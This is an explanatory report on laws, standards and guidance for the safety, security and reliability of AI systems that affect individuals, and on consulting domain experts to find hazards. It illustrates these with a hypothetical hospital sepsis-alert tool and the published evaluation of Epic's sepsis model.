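# Security, safety and reliability requirements for AI systems that affect individuals, and the use of domain experts to identify hazards

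## What the requirement says and the terms it uses

Safety, security and reliability requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, technical standards and official principles that require or urge developers to build systems that work dependably, withstand attack and do not expose people to unacceptable harm. They matter most for systems that directly affect individuals, such as software that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first, a bank decide whom to lend to, or a welfare office decide whose benefits to stop. Several also call for developers to ask domain experts, before release, what could go wrong. A domain expert is someone with deep working knowledge of the setting where the system will be used, such as a ward nurse or a benefits caseworker, whether or not they know anything about machine learning.

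The requirement to consult domain experts supports the requirement that the system be secure, safe and reliable. A system can pass every test against its specification even though the specification is wrong. Someone who has worked night shifts on a hospital ward may quickly notice such an error in a system meant for use there, and their advice is much more useful if the developer asks for it before the design is settled.

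### Two official statements

Both requirements appear in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper that sets out five principles for automated systems. They fall under the principle titled "Safe and Effective Systems", which applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services such as health care, credit or government benefits. This includes simple statistical formulas as well as neural networks.

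Developers should test extensively before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones, and should test the human operators as part of the system. They should then compare the results with those of the procedure the system would replace. The system should perform at least as well as humans currently do, both at launch and for as long as it runs. After launch, the operator should keep monitoring the system and be able to restore an earlier version that worked. The requirement includes little on security beyond the expectation that developers look for risks from purposeful misuse.

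The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was more specific about consultation than most. Its white paper says developers should consult the public throughout, but especially early on, before they introduce a system or make a large change to it. They should engage the affected communities directly and include "subject matter, sector-specific, and context-specific experts" along with experts on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The white paper does not define those three kinds of expert, but a natural reading for a hospital system is that an infectious-disease doctor knows the subject, a patient-safety officer knows how hospitals work in general, and a night nurse on a particular ward knows the context. The white paper says private companies may keep consultations confidential before a product launch.

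Developers should document the concerns people raise when consulted and reconsider the system in response. Their public reports should list the concerns and any decisions that followed. Those decisions can include not deploying the system or withdrawing one already in use. This would be the strongest part of the requirement if compliance were mandatory.

The Blueprint opens with a disclaimer that it is non-binding, is not US government policy and creates no legally enforceable rights. It was gone from the White House website by the day after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. Binding duties, where they exist, come from other sources, such as medical-device rules and the European Union's AI Act. The white paper is still useful as a short statement of what a careful developer would do. Its examples of what goes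 wrong otherwise include a real sepsis model, used at hundreds of hospitals, that performed worse than its designer had claimed.

An older standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers more countries. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" for their whole life, so that they function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. OECD recommendations are not legally binding either, but governments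 that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their best to implement them.

The OECD's Principle 1.4 gives security the same standing as safety, which is an improvement on the American text. The OECD is vaguer about consultation. The closest provision is in Principle 1.5, under which those who build and run AI should manage risk at every phase, "as appropriate" in co-operation with suppliers, users and other stakeholders, but domain experts are not named. Principle 1.4 also doesn't define how much risk is "unreasonable". In its commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD says that consumer-protection and similar laws already define this, and that governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI.

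### An invented sepsis tool

This section illustrates its terms with a hypothetical hospital tool that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, and delay makes it worse. The hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, and 500 of those patients develop sepsis. The tool reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, computes a score, and alerts the nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse then examines the patient and calls a doctor, who decides on treatment.

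It catches 80% of the patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Over a year that gives:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other patients | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The nurses receive 1,350 alerts, between three and four a day, and seven in ten are false alarms. About two patients a week develop sepsis without any alert. Whether the tool is good depends on information missing from the table, especially how many of those 500 cases the staff would have caught without the alerts, and how soon.

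### From hazard to harm

Most of the vocabulary of product safety goes back to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people drafting safety standards from the two main international standards bodies. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For AI, this definition is too narrow because it omits fundamental rights, and perhaps too broad because it includes all damage to property. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those two. The draft may still change, but its definition suits systems that affect individuals, so this report uses it from here on.

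An act can interfere with a person's rights without causing any other harm. For example, a stranger who reads a patient's records without consent interferes with the patient's privacy, even if the patient never learns of it. The draft's concept of an affected person is similarly broad. It covers anyone the system adversely affects, directly or indirectly, through its intended use or through misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the sepsis tool, this includes patients who have never heard of it and a patient whose nurse is away answering a false alarm about someone else.

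The laboratory's computer sends blood results to the tool over a data feed that sometimes runs late. When it does, the tool scores patients on old values. The late feed is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, even when it hurts nobody. One evening a man of seventy is developing sepsis while his newest blood result is stuck in a queue. His score stays under the threshold, so the tool sends no alert. The nurse, who has eleven other patients and is used to the tool, takes the lack of an alert as a good sign. The man is now in a *hazardous situation*, a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. The doctor orders antibiotics four hours later than if there had been an alert. The harm is the damage the infection does to the man's kidneys.

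*Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once things have started to go wrong. Some made-up figures show how the pieces fit. Suppose the feed runs late at the critical hour for 2% of the 500 patients with sepsis. That is ten people. The tool would have flagged eight of them. Suppose staff spot half of those eight anyway, so that four get their antibiotics late, and suppose that one delay in four causes lasting injury:

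500 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1 injury a year.

That is one in 10,000 admissions, or one in 500 patients with sepsis, which sounds much worse. Of the five numbers, the engineers can measure the 0.02 and the 0.8. The 0.5 depends on whether nurses still look for sepsis when the tool gives no alert, and someone who has worked on the ward probably has a better idea of that than anyone at the company. Severity is a separate factor and doesn't have to be a number. Everyone can agree that kidney failure is worse than an unnecessary blood test without agreeing on how many unnecessary tests would be as bad.

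If the developer adds an on-screen warning that a patient's results are out of date, the warning will prevent some of those delays. The risk that remains once protective measures are in place is the *residual risk*.

A *failure mode* is a way in which a system, part or step can go wrong. The term comes from reliability engineering. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of an international standard, gives the standard definition, "manner in which failure occurs". The laboratory feed can fail by delivering results late, delivering nothing, or attaching a result to the wrong patient. The standard applies to human action as well as to hardware and software, so a nurse dismissing an alert unread is also a failure mode of the whole system.

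Hazards and failure modes overlap only in part. If the feed stalls for ten minutes when no results are due, it has failed, but nobody is in danger. There can also be a hazard without a failure. The specification may allow 950 false alarms a year, but staff may still learn to ignore the alerts, including the 400 true ones.

### Four properties that come apart

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines *reliability* as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A claim that the sepsis tool is reliable therefore means little until somebody has specified what it must do, for how long, and on which wards.

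*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those the developer expected. Suppose the hospital buys a new blood analyser that reports one measurement in a different unit. A tool that had been reliable for two years may start producing nonsense because it is not robust to the change. The OECD commentary includes resistance to digital attack under robustness, while NIST mostly treats it as part of security.

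*Security* is protection against people who deliberately try to corrupt, misuse or extract information from a system. Engineers usually divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority, and a system is available if authorised people can reach and use it on demand. For the hospital, this means outsiders cannot read the patients' records, nobody can quietly change a blood result, and the nurse can open the tool when she needs it. With an AI system, attackers may also poison the data it learns from, craft inputs that fool it, or steal the model.

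ISO/IEC define *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that society, with its current values, accepts in the given context. A safe product therefore still has hazards, as all products do. Because the word is easily misread, the guide advises against using it as an adjective and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". NIST borrows a definition that sounds stricter, which says that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Read literally, this would rule out any sepsis tool that misses 100 patients a year. The ISO/IEC definition is the workable one, but it leaves somebody to decide which risks are acceptable.

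A system can have any of these properties and lack another. Suppose the specification requires the sepsis tool to recalculate every score once every six hours, and it does so on schedule for a year. By the definition above, it is perfectly reliable. But a patient who deteriorates ten minutes after a calculation will wait almost six hours for an alert, because the tool is doing what its designers required. More testing against the same specification would only confirm that it is reliable. Conversely, a tool that crashes twice a week is unreliable, but it may put nobody at unacceptable risk if the crashes are visible and the nurses then go back to checking every patient by hand.

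Security and safety are distinct in a similar way. The tool might have an excellent safety record, with fewer injuries than before the hospital bought it, even though anyone on the hospital network can switch off alerts for a patient of their choosing. The record covers a period in which nobody tried this, so it is poor evidence of what would happen if somebody did. A tool can also be very secure and quite unsafe, for instance if its developers protected it well against attack but trained it only on data from adults, and the hospital then uses it on children.

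The properties can also conflict. A login screen that times out after two minutes protects patients' records but leaves the nurse less time at the bedside. NIST says that analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake in the particular setting. It adds that subject-matter experts can help developers match their tests to the conditions of deployment. A test of the login screen would then time logins on a busy ward, by a nurse who has a patient waiting.

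## What laws and standards require, and whom they say to consult

NIST's framework, the OECD's recommendation and the Blueprint are voluntary, but three other sets of rules are binding: the European Union's AI Act, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructions to federal agencies, and the much older law on medical devices. They differ in which systems they cover and what evidence they require before release. All three are weaker than the Blueprint on consultation, and none flatly requires a developer to ask outside domain experts what could go wrong.

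| | Systems covered | Before release | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties of developers | High-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Risk management, testing, conformity assessment | Experts and outsiders "when relevant", in a non-binding recital |
| AI Act, duties of some users | Listed high-risk systems, from 2027 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Affected groups and independent experts, as an option, in a non-binding recital |
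| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | Testing and an impact assessment | A way to submit feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Medical-device law | Software with a medical purpose | Risk analysis, evidence that the device is safe and works | No general duty, but the risk analysts should know how people use the device |

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act puts most of its duties on *providers*, who develop a system and market it under their own name, and some on *deployers*, who use it in their work. For the sepsis tool, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

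The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if it is built for one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can have a loan. A tool that helps a welfare office decide whose benefits to stop would also be on the list. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. The sepsis tool would almost certainly qualify this way because the software is itself a medical device.

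A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that this kind of classification could create loopholes unless it was clarified. The Commission has since released draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

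The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed systems and a year later for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and postponed both. The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list.
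- 2 August 2028 for systems that are products or parts of products, including the sepsis tool.

A recital to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. National authorities had also been slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance.

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect for its type, those duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a company that sells the sepsis tool to private hospitals in July 2028, and never significantly changes its design, may never have to comply. This gives the company a reason to avoid significant changes, which is odd because medical software usually gets safer with continued improvement.

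The Omnibus could also reduce the duties on products. The Commission may limit specific requirements of the AI Act where a product law, such as the one on medical devices, already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit. Until it does, a medical-device company cannot be sure which parts of the Act it will have to follow.

### What the provider must show

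Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how large they are under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add any new risks found after release. It should design out the risks it can, add protections against the rest, and give deployers the information and training they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

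*Article 9* also requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. For the sepsis tool, a threshold might be catching at least 80% of patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flagging at most 10% of the rest. Setting the thresholds first is important because a company that has already seen its results can always choose ones that its system passes.

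Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. The late laboratory feed is such a fault, so the company can't dismiss it as the hospital's problem. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, for example by corrupting its training data.

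The Omnibus added a rule that a system meeting the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule doesn't apply to the sepsis tool, because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

Providers of most listed systems carry out the required compliance assessment themselves. For the sepsis tool, the independent body that already assesses it as a medical device would check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure.

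Most of this does not concern particular dangers of AI. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted by type. The raters classed 27 (31%) as addressing a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data or people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Another 40 required the provider to set up a process, and 20 required documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were about process.

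The 31% is approximate because the raters were all AI engineers or researchers with the same affiliation, and they agreed least about which requirements concerned AI risks. The finding about Article 9 is easier to trust because anyone can check it against the text. The article requires the provider to look for hazards but doesn't list any. For a hospital tool, people who work on wards have much of the knowledge needed to find them.

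### What the recitals say about experts

Article 9 contains no duty to consult those people, though it would be the natural place for one. The nearest thing is *Recital 65*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. It says that when choosing risk-management measures, the provider should explain its choices and, "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders".

A recital is introductory text that explains the purpose of a law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. A provider that consults nobody therefore doesn't break the Act by ignoring recital 65. Even if the recital were binding, the words "when relevant" would give the provider wide discretion over whether to consult anyone.

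Under this sentence, experts also come in late, when the provider is choosing measures for risks it has already identified. A night nurse could say whether an on-screen warning about old blood results would work. Nothing in the sentence suggests asking her which hazards the provider has missed, although she would probably be most useful for that.

The recital may still matter indirectly. Article 9 covers risks that are "reasonably foreseeable", and a regulator could ask to whom they must be foreseeable. If any nurse on the ward would have predicted a harm, a provider that consulted no nurses will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

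### Article 27 and the people affected

Article 27 separately requires some deployers to assess how a listed high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

The deployer describes how it will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national authority. A welfare office would have to do this for its benefits tool, but a hospital would not have to do it for the sepsis tool if that tool is high-risk only as a medical device, because Article 27 applies only to systems on the list.

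The wording on consultation is weaker still. Under *Recital 96*, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, deployers "could involve" representatives of the affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, called stakeholder involvement essential to these assessments. Mantelero (2025), a legal scholar, recommended a simple model that combines expert evaluation with participation by the people whose rights are at stake.

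The procedure doesn't push deployers towards either. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by Spain's consumer federation CECU, describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond filing a completed template. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office will supply the template, partly through an automated tool, and deployers can reuse parts of any data-protection assessment they have already done.

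A template will help people who don't know where to start, and there seem to be many of them. The Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and found that many of those who build, sell or use AI in high-risk areas did not know how to assess the risks systematically (FRA, 2025). But an official can complete a template without consulting anyone outside the office, and will then mostly record what people there already know.

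### What a harmonised standard does

The Act leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, public authorities must then prove that the system does not comply. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow one has to show for itself that its system meets the requirements.

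Of the three standards that matter most here, one is finished.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; gives a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment since May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, out for comment since May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |

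CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first standard to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard after a Commission decision in the Official Journal. According to the Estonian standards body EVS, it mainly serves Article 17, on quality management. A company that follows EN 18286 has good evidence that its procedures are in order, but gets no presumption that its list of hazards is adequate or that its system is accurate or secure enough.

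The two drafts would fill part of that gap by covering risk management and cybersecurity. They would not settle whether a system is accurate enough, because accuracy is a separate item in the Commission's request to the standards bodies. If the two drafts are published as standards on the forecast dates and the Commission takes about three months to approve each, as it did with EN 18286, companies with stand-alone systems will have roughly five to eight months to apply them before December 2027. Both drafts were already well behind schedule when they went out for comment.

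CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, covers attacks specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. For each type of attack, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It states that nobody can eliminate every risk. If a provider cannot use a recommended technique, it may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

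Among the drafts, *AI Risk Management* is the one that deals with consultation. It defines *consultation* as a "process of seeking views before making a decision", a definition taken from a standard on health and safety at work. Its notes add that consultation includes engaging with affected stakeholders, and that it helps to ensure that providers consider different views when they evaluate risks and decide which are acceptable. Like recital 65, the definition and notes don't mention consulting people to identify hazards.

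The draft defines *proxies* as representatives of groups that the system is likely to affect. Its examples include charities, advocacy groups, legal representatives, ombudspersons and independent experts who represent the public interest, vulnerable groups or particular social concerns. The company behind the sepsis tool could consult a charity for sepsis survivors, since it cannot easily identify the people who will develop sepsis in the future.

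But speaking for patients is a different job from explaining how a ward works. The night nurse doesn't represent the patients, and the charity that does may not know that blood results tend to arrive late on Sundays. So a company can consult proxies without talking to anyone who knows the setting. The definition also doesn't determine whether a company must consult anyone. That depends on the requirements that use the defined word, which may change before publication.

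Much depends on these documents, so it matters who writes them. The committee in charge draws on industry, academia and civil society, and members join through their national standards bodies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

### Rules for US federal agencies

The American rules described here are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the office's director sent to agencies in April 2025. The rules bind only the federal government, so a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs must follow them but a private hospital need not.

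The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Certain uses count as high-impact unless the agency documents why they are not, among them the medical functions of medical devices. National security systems are exempt, and the intelligence agencies need not follow the practices below. For everything else that is high-impact, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

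1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the model can query it and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data to run.
2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when to reassess. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews it, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
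3. Monitor the system in use and look for unforeseen problems, including changes in the setting.
4. Train the staff who operate it, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits significant harm.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give end users and the public an option to submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

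Only the first two practices must be complete before deployment. The second has two useful safeguards. One named person must sign, which makes that person answerable for the risk, and they must see the independent reviewer's comments before signing. But the reviewer works for the same agency and isn't required to know the field in which the AI will be used.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary.

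Pilot programmes are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. But the agency could also start a three-month pilot of the sepsis tool on one ward without completing the tests or the impact assessment, and some of the patients would be too ill to opt out. Patients in a pilot arguably need those protections more than later patients do, because less is known about the system.

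Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow the practices. If a system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. The memorandum gives outsiders few ways to check whether agencies have complied. Agencies report their compliance to OMB in periodic reviews, in the annual inventory of AI uses or on request. They must publish summaries of their waivers and of any decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, or state that they have none. They don't have to publish impact assessments or test results. Outsiders can therefore count an agency's exceptions, but a short list is weak evidence that the agency followed the practices well for its other systems. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a patient could not use it to make an agency disclose its impact assessment.

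### From consultation to feedback

The memorandum replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Young (2024) issued as OMB director under President Biden. The two memoranda have much in common, including the grounds for waivers, but differ most on whom to consult.

M-24-10 required agencies to consult affected communities about the design, development and use of AI that affected people's rights, and about how the agency was handling the risks. It suggested methods such as watching people use the system, holding public hearings and talking to federal employees' unions. If the feedback showed that the system would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to use it.

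The practice in M-25-21 still has "Consult" in its title, but it only requires an agency to provide an option to submit feedback, which could be a web form. With a form, the agency doesn't have to go to people and ask them. People must first know that the system exists, suspect that it has something to do with their problem, and find the page, and a patient whose sepsis went unflagged is unlikely to do any of these.

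The older duty to consult applied only to "rights-impacting" AI, and M-24-10 classified a tool that flags patients for treatment as "safety-impacting". The sepsis tool would have required consultation only if it was also rights-impacting.

Two other provisions of M-24-10 did apply to safety-impacting systems and were closer to what a hazard analyst would want. The impact assessment had to cover possible failure modes of the AI and of the broader system, including failures caused by the people using it. Testing had to take account of feedback from operators, who would have included the nurses. M-25-21 includes neither requirement in its lists of what to assess and test. An agency can still do both, but it could follow all seven practices without considering how the tool might fail on a busy night.

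### Medical devices

Medical device makers worked under similar rules long before the AI Act. Their main guide is ISO 14971, an international risk-management standard first published in 2000, with a current edition from 2019. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, judge the remaining risk, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. Article 9 of the AI Act follows much the same sequence. The European draft on AI risk management borrows from ISO 14971, including its definition of a risk-management file. Both documents require the company to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but don't specify what level is acceptable.

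ISO 14971 has a stronger provision on expertise than the AI Act. It requires the people who carry out the risk analysis to be competent, which includes, where appropriate, knowledge of the device, or similar ones, and of how people use it. A team made up entirely of machine-learning engineers would struggle to meet this requirement for a tool used on hospital wards. Hiring a nurse or consulting one would give the team this knowledge when it lists the hazards. However, the standard's definition of harm leaves out fundamental rights, so a manufacturer that followed only this standard could overlook a breach of patients' privacy.

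In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions in 2016, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. In 2022 the FDA gave an alert for sepsis as an example of software that it still regulates as a device. Since February 2026 its quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard on quality management for devices, which requires manufacturers to manage risk while they design and make a product. The FDA also recognises ISO 14971, so companies can cite it in their applications. Since 2023 the law has also required a plan for dealing with security weaknesses in devices that connect to a network.

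Non-binding FDA guidance from 2016 also recommends a final round of usability testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. For the sepsis tool, this would mean having at least 15 nurses handle alerts in realistic conditions before the tool reached a ward. The testing mainly checks whether nurses can use the finished design safely, so their comments come late, but a developer who follows the guidance will at least have watched some nurses use the tool.

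### Is an "appropriate level" too vague to test?

A common objection to the AI Act is that its standard of an "appropriate level" can't be tested. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds for robustness. Providers and authorities therefore don't know what a provider has to demonstrate. The paper warned that such general rules could lead to superficial compliance, in which a company chooses the tests it happens to pass.

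They argued that robustness means nothing until somebody specifies which aspect of performance has to hold steady and what kind of disturbance it has to withstand, and they did not conclude that the Act should have contained a number. They compared two studies of AI systems that detect disease in medical images. The kidney cancer researchers worried about deliberate manipulation, so they ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The tuberculosis researchers worried about a change of population, so they trained their system on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Both studies used the same general type of neural network and the same main measure of accuracy, but neither team could have learned what it needed from the other's test, and a single legal threshold for robustness would not have suited both.

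The level therefore has to depend on the context. Tamponi and colleagues proposed a layered framework in which general standards would set the principles and vocabulary, and standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there and suitable ways to test for them. A shared collection of methods, open to contributions from providers, would keep the framework up to date. They found that the standards then planned were still mostly general.

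The objection is right about Article 15 read alone. It is weaker when Article 15 is read with Article 9, which requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds before testing. An authority can then definitively answer whether the system met them. Whether they suited the purpose is harder to judge, since a company could set the sepsis tool's target at 60% of cases and call that appropriate.

To challenge the figure, the authority would need to know how many cases the staff already catch, how early they catch them, and how many false alarms nurses can handle before they start ignoring them. Doctors and nurses can supply much of this from experience and hospital records. The Act makes the right level depend on the setting, but it does not require the provider to consult anyone who works there.

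## How reliability is specified and measured

A reliability claim can be tested once it specifies a task, the conditions, a measure, a threshold and a confidence level. For the sepsis tool, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, the tool alerts the nurse to at least 80% of patients who develop sepsis on this hospital's adult wards, provided that blood results arrive within an hour.

The degree of confidence is easy to leave out. In the example year, the tool caught 400 of 500 patients, or 80%. Any such count depends partly on chance, because the patients differ from year to year. The usual 95% interval runs from about 76% to 83%, so the year's figures don't establish the claim. To establish it, the tool would have had to catch about 416 of the 500. If the tool had been tested on only 50 patients with sepsis and caught 40, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from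 67% to 89%.

The task also needs a definition of sepsis, since doctors have more than one. *Transforming sepsis management*, an article on AI tools for the condition, reports that the case definition and how common sepsis is in the data both strongly influence measured performance. The company should therefore fix the definition before testing, as it does its thresholds.

### Which errors to count

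The counts for the sepsis tool give several different measures:

| Measure | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients the tool got right | (400 + 8,550) / 10,000 | 89.5% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis who had an alert | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of alerts that were right | 400 / 1,350 | 30% |
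| False-alarm rate | Share of other patients the tool flagged | 950 / 9,500 | 10% |

When a condition is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a system handles people who don't have it. A program that never sent an alert would be right about all 9,500 patients without sepsis and score 95%, which is higher than 89.5%. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, made the same point about an app whose claimed accuracy in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, was 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

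Precision has a different weakness because it depends on where the hospital uses the tool. Suppose recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, but the hospital moves the tool to a ward where only 1% of patients develop sepsis. Of 10,000 patients there, 100 develop it and 80 of them get an alert, along with 990 of the others. Only 7% of alerts are now right, so the nurses will probably stop believing the tool much sooner.

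Developers often summarise a tool by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many alerts nurses will get at the single threshold they work with, or how many of those alerts will be right.

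Lowering that threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. For example, a lower threshold might catch 450 patients a year instead of 400, but flag 1,900 others instead of 950. That would be 19 extra false alarms for each extra patient caught. If a nurse needs ten minutes to deal with each false alarm, the extra 950 would take about 158 hours a year. But missing a patient can delay treatment, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

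Statistics can't determine whether that is a good trade. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe one way to make the judgement explicit: multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that reflects how much worse it is. They add that this method assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which some people reject. The F-score, a popular alternative, combines precision and recall into one number, but it doesn't show which kind of error the system makes. It seems better to report the two error counts separately and let people who know the ward debate them.

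None of these measures shows how many patients the staff would have caught without the tool. To assess this, engineers can use hospital records to count the patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged before the staff acted.

### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that the White House white paper gave as a warning came from Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

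The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model was right about 80% of the time, while a program that never alerted would have been right 93% of the time. The model could have helped most with sepsis patients to whom staff had not given antibiotics promptly, but it flagged only 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis patients.

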